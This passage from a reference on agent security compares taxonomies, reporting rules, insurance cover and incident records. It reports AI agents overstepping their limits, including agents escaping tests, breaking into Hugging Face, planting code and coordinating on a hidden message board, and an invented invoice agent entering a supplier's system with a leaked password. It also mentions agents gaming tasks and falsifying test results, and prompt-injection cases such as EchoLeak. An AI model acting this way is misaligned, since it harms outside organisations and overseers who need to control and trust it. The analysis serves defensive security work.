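Defenders of the taxonomies can reply that they offer more than ranks. MITRE ATLAS also grades techniques by maturity. In ascending order, "feasible" is for research results, "demonstrated" is for techniques that have worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" is for techniques that a threat actor has used in a real incident.

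These grades are a good answer to the complaint that frameworks mix proven attacks with speculation. A security team with little time can filter for "realized" techniques and be fairly sure that somebody has used them. Nguyen and colleagues' list of 193 threats would benefit from the same grading.

The grades don't measure how often an attack works, and a less reliable attack can get a higher grade. An attack that works 81% of the time in a simulated office might be graded only "feasible", while one that fails a thousand times and then works once against a real company is graded "realized". The top grade also requires a threat actor, so an accident can't raise a technique's grade, however much damage it does.

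OWASP is developing a severity measure, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Invicti includes it among the nine frameworks to which the 2026 list maps its entries. Scoring individual vulnerabilities is better than ranking categories, because two findings with the same label can then get different scores. For example, the severity of the list's entry on hidden context exposure ranges from "informational" to "critical", depending on what the hidden text contains and what an attacker can do with it. A company can use the mapping from that entry to AIVSS to find the scoring rules, but someone still has to score the actual flaw.

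The scoring rules would also have to handle problems that are rare in ordinary software. The score should depend on the agent's permissions, since the same injection can do much more harm if the agent can make payments than if it can only read. It should also state how many attempts the attacker gets and when the agent was tested, because new attacks can raise the success rate against an unchanged agent from 11% to 81%. Even then, scorers may disagree, as they did over EchoLeak under a much older scoring system.

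### Should a rank match the test results?

A rank can differ from measured frequency for good reasons. The most dangerous problem isn't always the best one to fix first, because repairs differ in cost and effectiveness. Suppose prompt injection costs a company an expected $200,000 a year, and a $100,000 detector would halve that. Unneeded permissions cost it $60,000 a year, and $5,000 of work would prevent 90% of the loss. The detector saves $1 for each dollar spent, while removing the permissions saves almost $11, so the company should start with the permissions even though the injections do more damage.

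This is roughly the advice that comes with the 2026 list, whose leaders recommend designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth would therefore spend less on hardening an agent's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out that every defence against prompt injection makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible. Removing a permission, by contrast, prevents the agent from using it at all.

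But if cost of repair is a reason to depart from the measurements, that would favor ranking excessive agency above prompt injection. OWASP's order makes more sense as a list of what worries experts most, adjusted for past incidents. Patel made the same distinction to ReversingLabs, saying that the votes reflect practitioners' concerns and the incidents reflect actual harm. Both are useful, but readers can't easily recover either from a single combined number. A buyer who asks suppliers about "the top three risks" probably hasn't considered whether the number represents concern or harm.

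Exposure is also a good reason for a rank to differ from a test result, since a weakness shared by thousands of companies deserves more attention than an equally severe one in a rare system. An industry-wide list can reflect only average exposure. The operator of an agent that answers public email has good reason to put prompt injection first, because the agent reads strangers' text all day. If an agent reads only its own company's price list, it will rarely encounter a hostile instruction, so its operator could sensibly start with misinformation, ranked seventh, and check whether the agent quotes the right prices.

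## Do regulators look where the taxonomies point?

When a company translates its findings badly, most of the harm falls on the company and its customers. The harm would spread much further if officials also thought about agents in the taxonomies' categories, because they might write rules only for the failures listed there. Taxonomies clearly influence some of the questions that officials and insurers ask, but they have had little visible effect on what companies must report. The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have influenced the main US guidance on uninstructed actions more than any taxonomy did.

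A category could steer attention in three ways. Lawmakers could use it to define which events companies must report, or an agency or auditor could build it into the questions they ask. Buyers and insurers could also demand evidence about it, which would put pressure on companies even if no regulator acted. Some of the public bodies involved aren't strictly regulators. NIST, for example, writes standards and guidance but doesn't enforce them.

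Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list, wants agents to have read-only tools and to act within the user's limited identity. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. But security engineers have taught this principle, known as least privilege, since the 1970s, so the agencies would almost certainly have recommended it even if OWASP had never existed.

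Suppose a reader is 50% confident that OWASP influenced the agencies. If the agencies had a 99% chance of recommending least privilege with OWASP's influence and a 95% chance without it, finding that advice would raise the reader's confidence only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. A more distinctive match, such as an entry's name or number, would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 20% chance of appearing with OWASP's influence and a 1% chance without it, finding it would raise the reader's confidence to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or 95%.

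### What do companies have to report?

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying incident. The EU and US rules differ mostly on which incidents qualify.

An invented case shows the differences. A company operating in Europe and the US uses an agent to check invoices and has told it to use only the company's own records. One invoice doesn't match. The agent finds a password that the supplier accidentally published, logs in to the supplier's system and downloads its order history. Nobody told it to do this, and no attacker was involved.

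Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Constantin puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The invoice agent had no malicious purpose, and it used a real password rather than a product flaw. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products, but the agent's maker could reasonably argue that nothing had compromised its product. Constantin notes that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent.

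**The EU AI Act.** This law has a trigger based on harm. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems have reporting duties that are being phased in, but an ordinary invoice agent isn't a high-risk system. The developer of the underlying model may have a separate duty if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. One downloaded order history probably doesn't reach the reporting threshold, although personal data in it could raise a question about fundamental rights.

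The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. The supplier's loss might count if it was serious enough, but the duty to report falls on the model's developer, who may never learn what an invoice agent did at a customer's office.

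The invoice agent's action most easily fits the definition of a control incident used by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, because the agent acted without instruction and broke an explicit limit. The company would still have to decide whether the incident was "significant". The agencies' ten practices, all voluntary, include notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly.

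| Rule | Main trigger | Who reports | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A malicious actor exploits a product flaw, or a severe incident affects a product's security | Manufacturer | Probably not reportable |
| AI Act | One of the listed serious harms | Provider of a high-risk system or of a model with systemic risk | Probably not reportable |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer that signed the code | Reportable if the breach is serious |
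| US practices | Significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents | Covered if significant, but voluntary |

If an attacker planted the instruction in an invoice, the event is no longer a control incident. If the attacker exploited a flaw in the agent product itself, the product's manufacturer may have to report within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act. The outcome under the AI Act stays the same because it depends on the harm.

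A rule triggered only by harm avoids disputes over whether an agent was hijacked or acted on its own, but it excludes incidents that are serious warning signs yet cause no damage. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of real-world harm after its agents tried to plant malicious code. A similar event in the EU might therefore fall below the AI Act's threshold.

None of these triggers is an OWASP category or an ATLAS technique. The EU adopted both laws in 2024, before OWASP had a list for agents, so that list can't have shaped them. The Cyber Resilience Act assumes an adversary, as the attack taxonomies do, but their common background in computer security is enough to explain this.

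The US may soon have a wider reporting duty. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a pending rule that would require critical infrastructure organisations to report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, which was still under White House review in November 2026. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. Those requests may affect what CISA learns about agents more than any change to a taxonomy would.

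### Where do officials' questions come from?

CISA's reporting form is the clearest example of a taxonomy shaping what an agency asks. On 9 November 2026, CISA released a version that frames questions about observed activity in the terms of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. The form also has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. The influence is direct, since CISA names ATT&CK and says it is familiar to the cyber community.

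CISA expects better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. This could be very useful for incidents involving agents. If agents from one badly contained test broke into five companies, the companies' reports might list the same techniques, and CISA could spot the connection before the companies did.

The invoice agent is harder to describe on such a form. The company might choose "hacking" because the agent entered another firm's system, or "insider threat" because the agent worked for the company. Either answer leaves out that nobody wanted the break-in. The company might also decide that questions about adversary behaviour don't apply to its case and file no report.

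That last possibility could distort what an agency believes about agents. Suppose 100 serious incidents occur in a year, 60 of them attacks and 40 uninstructed actions. Companies report 30 of the attacks but only four of the uninstructed actions, because the form doesn't seem to apply to such actions. The agency would then think uninstructed actions make up about 12% of serious incidents, not 40%. These numbers are invented, and the actual effect could be much smaller. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, so its information about private companies is incomplete anyway.

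NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security had a broader scope. NIST asked about hostile inputs and poisoned models, but also about models that harm security without any hostile input, for instance by gaming the specification of their task. OWASP had published its Rogue Agents entry a month earlier, but AI researchers had been writing about specification gaming for years, so this overlap is also weak evidence that OWASP influenced NIST.

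Taxonomies came into that consultation through the replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent NIST their coverage study, which presents agent security largely as a matter of gaps in existing documents. It is unclear whether this changed NIST's plans. NIST's later work covers both uninstructed actions, in its October practices, and attacks on agents, which its November draft classifies.

NIST's workshop on incident management in May 2026 also covered more than attacks. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, divided AI incidents into intentional ones, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions, data drift and user error. Google listed both prompt injection and an agent that draws an incorrect inference and takes the wrong action. Officials who attended heard about failures without an attacker before the major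 incidents of July.

NIST says a federal directive prompted the report, IR 8621. Its areas for future work include monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users. This division matters in the invoice case because the model's developer, the agent's maker and the company using the agent could each assume that another will report the event.

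The questions investigated in an audit may depend more on the auditor than on the framework. The October practices recommend working with independent external auditors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics want AI companies to rely less on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have much more experience with intrusions. But METR and Redwood's investigators examined why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and how those agents recruited one another, which a team hired only to secure the network might not have done.

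### Do identity and access get attention because controls already exist?

Officials can act faster on a problem if they already have tools for it. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. These standards let companies check who a user is, what they may do and which program acted on their behalf. Nothing equally mature exists for stopping an agent from cheating at a task it is allowed to do.

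The October practices offer a partial test of this explanation, because NIST, NSA and CISA mark where their advice matches an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The first practice, on technical controls, contains ten measures, and the agencies cite the framework for eight of them. One exception is a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, for which they cite only NIST's incident response guide. The other is giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task, for which they cite nothing.

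The agencies recommended some measures that the framework's outcomes didn't cover, but most of their advice on technical controls builds on those outcomes. The framework explicitly influenced their advice, although it is not one of the AI taxonomies.

The references can also hide what is new. Three of the ten measures cite the same outcome, PR.IR-01, which covers protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access and use. One limits communication between agents, another restricts agents' ability to persist or copy themselves, and the third limits network access. A company with a good firewall might record PR.IR-01 as complete and still let its agents organise on a shared message board. The guide lists the three measures separately, but a crosswalk that keeps only the code would merge them.

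Identity and access also deserve much of the attention they get, since removing an unneeded permission helps no matter what made the agent go wrong. The agents that entered Hugging Face used working credentials. An official who read about that intrusion would have good reason to start with access controls, even without having heard of OWASP.

Regulators can be right to start with the tools available, even when another problem is larger. Suppose an identity standard takes one year to write and then prevents 20 units of harm a year, while a standard against cheating takes four years and then prevents 40 a year. The cheating standard doesn't catch up until the end of year seven, when each has prevented 120 units. An agency that can pursue only one, and expects agents to change completely within five years, should choose the identity standard.

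The danger is that the agency never returns to the second problem. An agent that falsifies test results may need every permission it has, and checking its identity would only confirm which agent falsified them. Identity work probably began early and became detailed quickly because controls already existed. That early progress doesn't show that officials think identity is the whole problem.

### What do insurers ask for?

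Insurers can influence companies much as regulators do, by refusing cover or charging more when a control is missing. The best evidence that insurers use the taxonomies comes from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that insurers refer to the OWASP and MITRE catalogues as evidence for deciding whom to insure and at what price. Its examples include the insurer AIUC's audit standard and the pricing of a product warranty from Armilla.

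The study by Leung and colleagues itself relies on the catalogues. It compares 55 threats, including all ten entries from OWASP's list for agents, with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, mostly from public material.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
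| Neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

The 243 is an upper limit on visible cover. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it. They didn't examine signed contracts, which could cover less than the descriptions suggest.

Insurance cover doesn't follow OWASP's ranking. Nine products claim to cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Intellectual property has no entry of its own in OWASP's 2026 list, and misinformation, the entry closest to hallucination, ranks seventh. EchoLeak was possible because private data, hostile content and a way to send data out were combined, and no product explicitly covers or excludes that combination. Two months after OWASP's separate list of risks from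 agent skills appeared, insurers hadn't updated their policies for it.

Recorded incidents don't explain the pattern either. Leung and colleagues cite a companion paper that matched the same threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but the incident data contain no cases of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The comparison is a little unfair to insurers, because gradual decline rarely makes the news. Munich Re has insured against drops in performance since 2018, perhaps because they are easy to define in a contract. As with identity, insurers may be focusing on what they already know how to measure.

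The label could determine which insurer, if any, pays the invoice agent's company. Its cyber insurer might call the event unauthorised access, a specialist insurer might call it an agent failure, and a third might refuse to pay under an AI exclusion. Leung and colleagues say an attack that spreads through linked accounts could fit all three descriptions at once. Their coding suggests that cover depends heavily on the choice of policy, since AIUC claims to cover 44 of the 55 threats, while one exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley removes cover for 39.

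To support its insurance claim, the company would have to show what it permitted the agent to do, what the agent did, and that the policy covers the resulting loss. A taxonomy entry such as "Rogue Agents" establishes none of these. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) argues that the OWASP lists and the NIST AI RMF catalogue hazards and controls but don't specify the proof an insurer needs after a loss.

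A compliance label is even less useful for pricing insurance, because a finding tends to lose its frequency and cost when someone reduces it to a label. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that any insurance market is founded on data about what goes wrong, why, how often and at what cost. It recommends collecting data on near-misses as well as harm, and warns that out-of-court settlements leave the public record incomplete.

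Insurers also have trouble checking the answers they get. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their clients run or whether the controls clients describe exist. Suppose two companies both say they have addressed the OWASP Top 10, but one has expected losses of $2,000 a year and the other $18,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each $10,000 a year to break even. The safer company may refuse to pay five times its expected loss, and the insurer would then cover only the riskier one and expect to lose $8,000 a year. It would have to raise its price or stop offering cover.

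Taxonomies therefore do influence what insurers ask, but insurers have strong reasons to want more than the taxonomies provide.

### Do incidents move agencies more than lists do?

The October 2026 practices are the best evidence that regulators look where the taxonomies point. Johnson notes that the agencies published them after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The timing alone doesn't prove that the summer's events led to the guide, since the agencies could have planned it earlier.

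The content of the advice is stronger evidence. The agencies recommend restricting agents to intended communication channels to prevent unauthorised coordination. They also recommend looking for places where agents could persist. This advice closely fits the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents organised on an improvised message board. If the agencies had worked mainly from OWASP's entry on communication between agents, they would more likely have recommended verifying who sent each message.

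Still, officials were attending to agents well before that summer. On 1 May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls it the first coordinated guidance from several governments specifically on agent security, aimed at high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure. AEGIS is Forrester's own framework, so a private firm was translating official advice into its categories. Wording can therefore also pass from government documents into taxonomies.

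The dates rule out some simple explanations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The EU code of practice names loss of control as a systemic risk |
| December 2025 | OWASP publishes its list for agents |
| January 2026 | NIST asks about models that harm security without hostile input |
| May 2026 | The Five Eyes agencies publish guidance, and NIST's workshop covers unintended actions |
| July 2026 | Agents in OpenAI's and the UK institute's tests act against outsiders |
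| October 2026 | US agencies define control incidents |
| November 2026 | CISA releases its ATT&CK-based form |

The EU code is the strongest evidence that officials also find categories outside security taxonomies. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it names deception and resistance to changed goals as possible sources. Its drafters wrote this before OWASP's Rogue Agents entry existed and before the incidents of 2026, but they could draw on years of research about misaligned AI.

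Incidents may mainly affect the timing and detail of what regulators publish. NIST was already considering failures that involve no attacker in January, but the US agencies published a definition and a set of practices only after agents had broken into real companies. The agencies may have taken the concept from the research and the workshop, and finished the work because of the summer's events. The documents don't show how much each contributed.

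None of this evidence isolates the effect of a taxonomy, but a fairly cheap experiment could. Researchers could randomly split a group of officials in half, give one half full descriptions of 20 real incidents and the other half only the framework labels, and ask each official to choose five incidents to investigate. If the officials who saw only the labels chose fewer failures without an attacker, the labels would be steering attention away from those failures. If both groups chose much the same incidents, the losses in translation would still matter to the engineers who have to fix the agents, but much less to the officials who oversee them.

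## Can the translation be made to lose less?

The easiest way to lose less in translation is to attach a short record of the finding to its label. Clearer category rules, case studies and faster updates also help, but each prevents only some of the losses.

### What do taxonomies add to raw findings?

Any useful category discards detail, because a taxonomy with a separate category for every finding would be no easier to use than the original reports. In return, taxonomies have several uses that raw findings don't.

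Compliance taxonomies give people a shared vocabulary, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues name as an aim of OWASP's list for agents. Without one, a company searching for earlier cases has to guess what other people called the problem.

Shared categories also allow comparisons that nobody could make from separate reports. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 publicly reported events, sorts incidents by the kind of system involved and by what set them off. It applies the same categories to InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. The tests cover three of the registry's twelve kinds of system, and every test involves an attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would therefore not test for the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm.

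A small company without researchers won't read 487 incident records, but it can work through ten questions about its agent. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list for LLM applications in the first 48 hours. Its GenAI Security Project has since published longer advice for developers and defenders in *Securing Agentic Applications V2*.

Taxonomies are also useful in contracts. A buyer can require a supplier to address every entry in a named edition of a list, and neither side can later change the wording. A contract that cited only findings would cover only attacks that somebody had already tried.

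A company can use more than one taxonomy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that having several is useful because some classify the causes of incidents and others classify the harm. By contrast, they argue that inconsistent legal definitions of an incident cause friction, because a definition determines what a company has to do. They also ask whether categories can cover everything without overlapping and still be informative. The mixed labels for the Hugging Face intrusion suggest that this is unlikely for agents, so a company also has to decide which details to keep alongside the label.

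### Written rules for borderline cases

Analysts often disagree about a label because the category's definition is only a sentence or two long. Cisco addresses this with a "constitution" for each category, a document with required elements, decision logic, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. A language model reads the whole document each time it classifies something.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) explains how Cisco writes detailed definitions, called constitutions. Models from different vendors use a constitution to label the same conversations, and a disagreement suggests a gap in its rules. Software traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The constitution for harassment is now more than 300 lines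 long.

The method makes labels more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in roughly 23 of every 1,000 conversations when given a paragraph-long definition, but in only 0.4 of every 1,000 when given the constitution. People benefit less from so much detail. Three human annotators applying the constitution for non-violent crime did not all agree on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three models.

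Berlin and Swanda tested only harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Cisco has also written constitutions for excessive agency, goal drift and reward hacking, which are used to judge the whole course of an agent's actions, but it hasn't published comparable results for them. Agent behavior may be harder to classify, because the deciding fact is sometimes missing from the logs. Two models can also agree perfectly on a badly drawn rule, so their consistency doesn't show that the classifications are accurate.

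Secrecy is another drawback. Berlin and Swanda didn't release the constitutions because the documents contain harmful examples that someone could misuse, so a customer who disputes a label can't check the ruling behind it.

Shorter public rules would solve part of the problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a one-sentence test for each entry in OWASP's list for agents. For example, ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) requires a component that is hostile, compromised or tampered with. OWASP's launch post put the GitHub MCP exploit in ASI04, but this test would have excluded it because the attack worked with fully trusted tools.

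Better rules put findings under the right label, but they don't restore what the label leaves out, such as how often the attack works.

### Case studies attached to categories

ATLAS links its case studies to techniques, so a reader who starts from a technique's label can look up an attack that used the technique and see the steps in order. MITRE has also begun to turn attacks into playbooks that a company can run. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks, with supporting code, for trying prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot with a choice of models. A playbook preserves the conditions of an attack better than prose does, and a company that runs it gets a result for its own system.

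The main drawbacks are that somebody has to investigate each case and that the selection is biased, because a catalogue includes only published cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* shows how much the choice of sources can affect the results. It has 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm. One research blog, Embrace The Red, accounts for 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Without that blog, the share involving real harm rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. None of these percentages is an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

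One extra field can prevent some misreadings. The registry marks EchoLeak as "demonstrated", because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the Replit deletion as "realized". A reader who saw both in a list without that field could easily assume that EchoLeak had victims too.

### Reports that keep conditions and rates

Much of the loss happens before anyone chooses a label. *The Agent Incident Registry* has a field for the agent's access to tools, and the value is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the public sources also don't show whether the safeguards worked. Later analysts can't recover these facts, so the person who first reports a failure has to write them down.

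Existing reporting forms often omit details that developers need to fix a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Developers said they need the model's version and the product through which the reporter used it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. A report about "Claude" could concern the website, the developer interface or another company's coding tool.

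Longpre and colleagues' replacement, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows only the questions that fit the case. Reporters answer early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Like a 2025 proposal that Longpre also led, FLARE-AI accepts flaws of every kind, including failures without an attacker. Reporters can send the same machine-readable report to several developers and databases. FLARE-AI also uses categories from OWASP's lists, which shows that one report can contain both a taxonomy label and fuller detail. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

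Describing an agent's behaviour takes more detail than describing a chatbot's answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts, including a leader of OWASP's list for agents, to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It distinguishes what the agent was able to do from what it did. For example, an agent may have 20 tools but use only two, or be designed to wait for approval but act without it. The paper also recommends recording who started the task, whose identity the agent used for each tool, and what the agent read from and wrote to memory.

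Even a good incident report can't supply a success rate, which has to come from tests. A good test record therefore needs counts of both attempts and successes, and incident reports usually include neither.

### What does the Agent Control Standard add?

OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a technical specification for supervising agents while they run. The standard could help with the translation problem mainly by producing some of the missing evidence automatically. It contains no new risk categories.

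Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes the basic mechanism, called a hook. Before an agent acts, the software running it pauses and sends the details to a separate "Guardian Agent". If an email agent is about to send an invoice, the Guardian receives the tool, the recipient and the earlier steps. It can then allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask for approval or defer the decision. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* presents this as a way to write a safety policy once and enforce it across agent platforms.

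The draft Agent Control Standard, version 0.1.0, has a mandatory core and several optional profiles. Most of the facts that compliance labels lose belong to the optional profiles.

| Fact about a finding | Where the standard could supply it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Optional inventory of components |
| Tools and what they can do | Optional inventory of components |
| Source of an instruction | Optional provenance profile |
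| Actions the Guardian refused | Mandatory core |
| Success rate in tests, harm, remedy | Outside its scope |

Records of refused actions could be valuable because they capture near-misses that would otherwise leave little trace. An operator could count how often an agent tried to email a stranger, even if no message was sent. But a company could comply with the core of the Agent Control Standard and still have no inventory of its models. The core's tamper-evident log also only has to cover details about each step, not the full content of the request. A buyer who sees that a product "supports the Agent Control Standard" should therefore ask which profiles it supports.

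### What does faster revision break?

Frequent updates close gaps sooner but make it harder to compare one year with another. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Under that taxonomy, most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the taxonomy would make its categories meaningful again, but counts from before and after the revision would not be comparable.

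Findings recorded by code can be misread if the taxonomy later reuses the code, as Cisco's did. In the first version, OB-002 meant jailbreaks. Nine months later, Cisco merged jailbreaks into OB-001 and gave OB-002 to Agentic Autonomy Failures. Suppose a company recorded 30 findings under OB-002 before the change and five after it. A chart of findings by code would show a fall of 83%, although the two numbers count different problems. A crosswalk written for the first version would also map the new findings to jailbreak defences, even for an agent that nobody had attacked.

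Keeping a crosswalk current takes work too. Rechecking the links from all 51 vulnerabilities in OWASP's crosswalk to ATLAS after each monthly release would mean 612 checks a year, or 102 hours at ten minutes each, for one framework out of 25.

Publishers could avoid the worst of this by never reusing a code. *The Agent Incident Registry* follows that rule for its records, whose identifiers are permanent. A publisher could also label a sample of old findings under both editions. If 100 findings in an old category become 60 in one new category and 40 in another, readers can adjust the earlier totals. Language models make such relabelling easy, but only if companies have kept the original findings and not just the codes.

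### One finding, written twice

The email agent from the start of this reference sent an invoice to a stranger in 12 of 100 test runs. With only a label, that finding is recorded as "LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, high". The short record below keeps the label and adds details invented for this example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| Model version | Model X, version 4.1, tested 1 December 2026 |
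| Permissions | Reads the whole inbox, sends to any address without approval |
| Source of instruction | One line hidden in an email from an outsider |
| Attempts | 100 runs, one email each, same wording |
| Successes | 12 |
| Harm | One invoice disclosed per success, in a test with no real customers |
| Remedy | Send only to addresses already in the supplier database |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change |

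A company that sees only the label might buy a detector for malicious instructions. Suppose the detector costs $15,000 a year and stops half of these attacks, while limiting the recipients costs $2,000 and stops all of them. The company expects 50 such emails a year, and each leaked invoice costs it $4,000. Its expected loss is then:

50 × 0.12 × $4,000 = $24,000 a year

The detector would save $12,000, which is less than it costs. Limiting the recipients would save $24,000 and cost $2,000. With the record, the company would therefore remove a permission instead of buying a detector. The permissions and remedy fields suggest the better repair, and the company needs the rate to see that the detector isn't worth its price.

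The expiry date applies only to the 12% figure. A new model might obey the hidden line more or less often, so the company should repeat the test. The remedy, limiting recipients, would still work.

### Objections to fuller records

Some detail is deliberately left out in translation to protect confidential information. A list of permissions reveals how a company's systems work, and an agent's full history may contain customers' data. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company to force it to disclose secrets in its incident report. They recommend that standardised reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough to contain several incidents each, so that readers can't identify a company from a rare combination of details.

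This is a strong argument against publishing all the evidence, but a weaker one against keeping it. A company can store the full evidence, give its customers the short record and publish only the category. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where reporting some events is mandatory, but the rules protect reporters from punishment and require identifying details to be removed.

**Help to attackers.** Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target, and FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. The record above would help an attacker somewhat, since it reveals that hidden text in an email can work. It omits the wording, which the buyer doesn't need for the decision. Researchers often wait for a repair before publishing, but prompt injection has no complete repair, so waiting for one could mean never telling customers.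 A supplier could instead share the record under a confidentiality agreement.

Longpre and colleagues expect large organisations to find it easier than small firms will to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. Storing every message, tool call and memory change would burden a small firm much more than filling in the short nine-line record. The expensive part of that record is the test, which a small buyer can ask its supplier to run. A supplier that hasn't tested can write "unknown", which is more informative than a label from which the buyer might assume a test took place.

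Writing "12 of 100" instead of "12%" guards against false precision because it lets the reader calculate how uncertain the rate is. The 95% interval for 12 successes in 100 runs is about 7% to 20%, so the expected loss in the example could be between $14,000 and $40,000. At the upper end, the detector would be worth its price if the company had no alternative. Limiting the recipients is worthwhile across the whole range.

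The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the choice of attack. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), the success rate of a single attack family could differ by 80 to 89 percentage points between models, so an average over several families can hide a serious weakness. A supplier could also get a low rate by choosing a weak attack. The record should therefore name the attack and who ran it, and a buyer should give little weight to a low rate if the record names neither.
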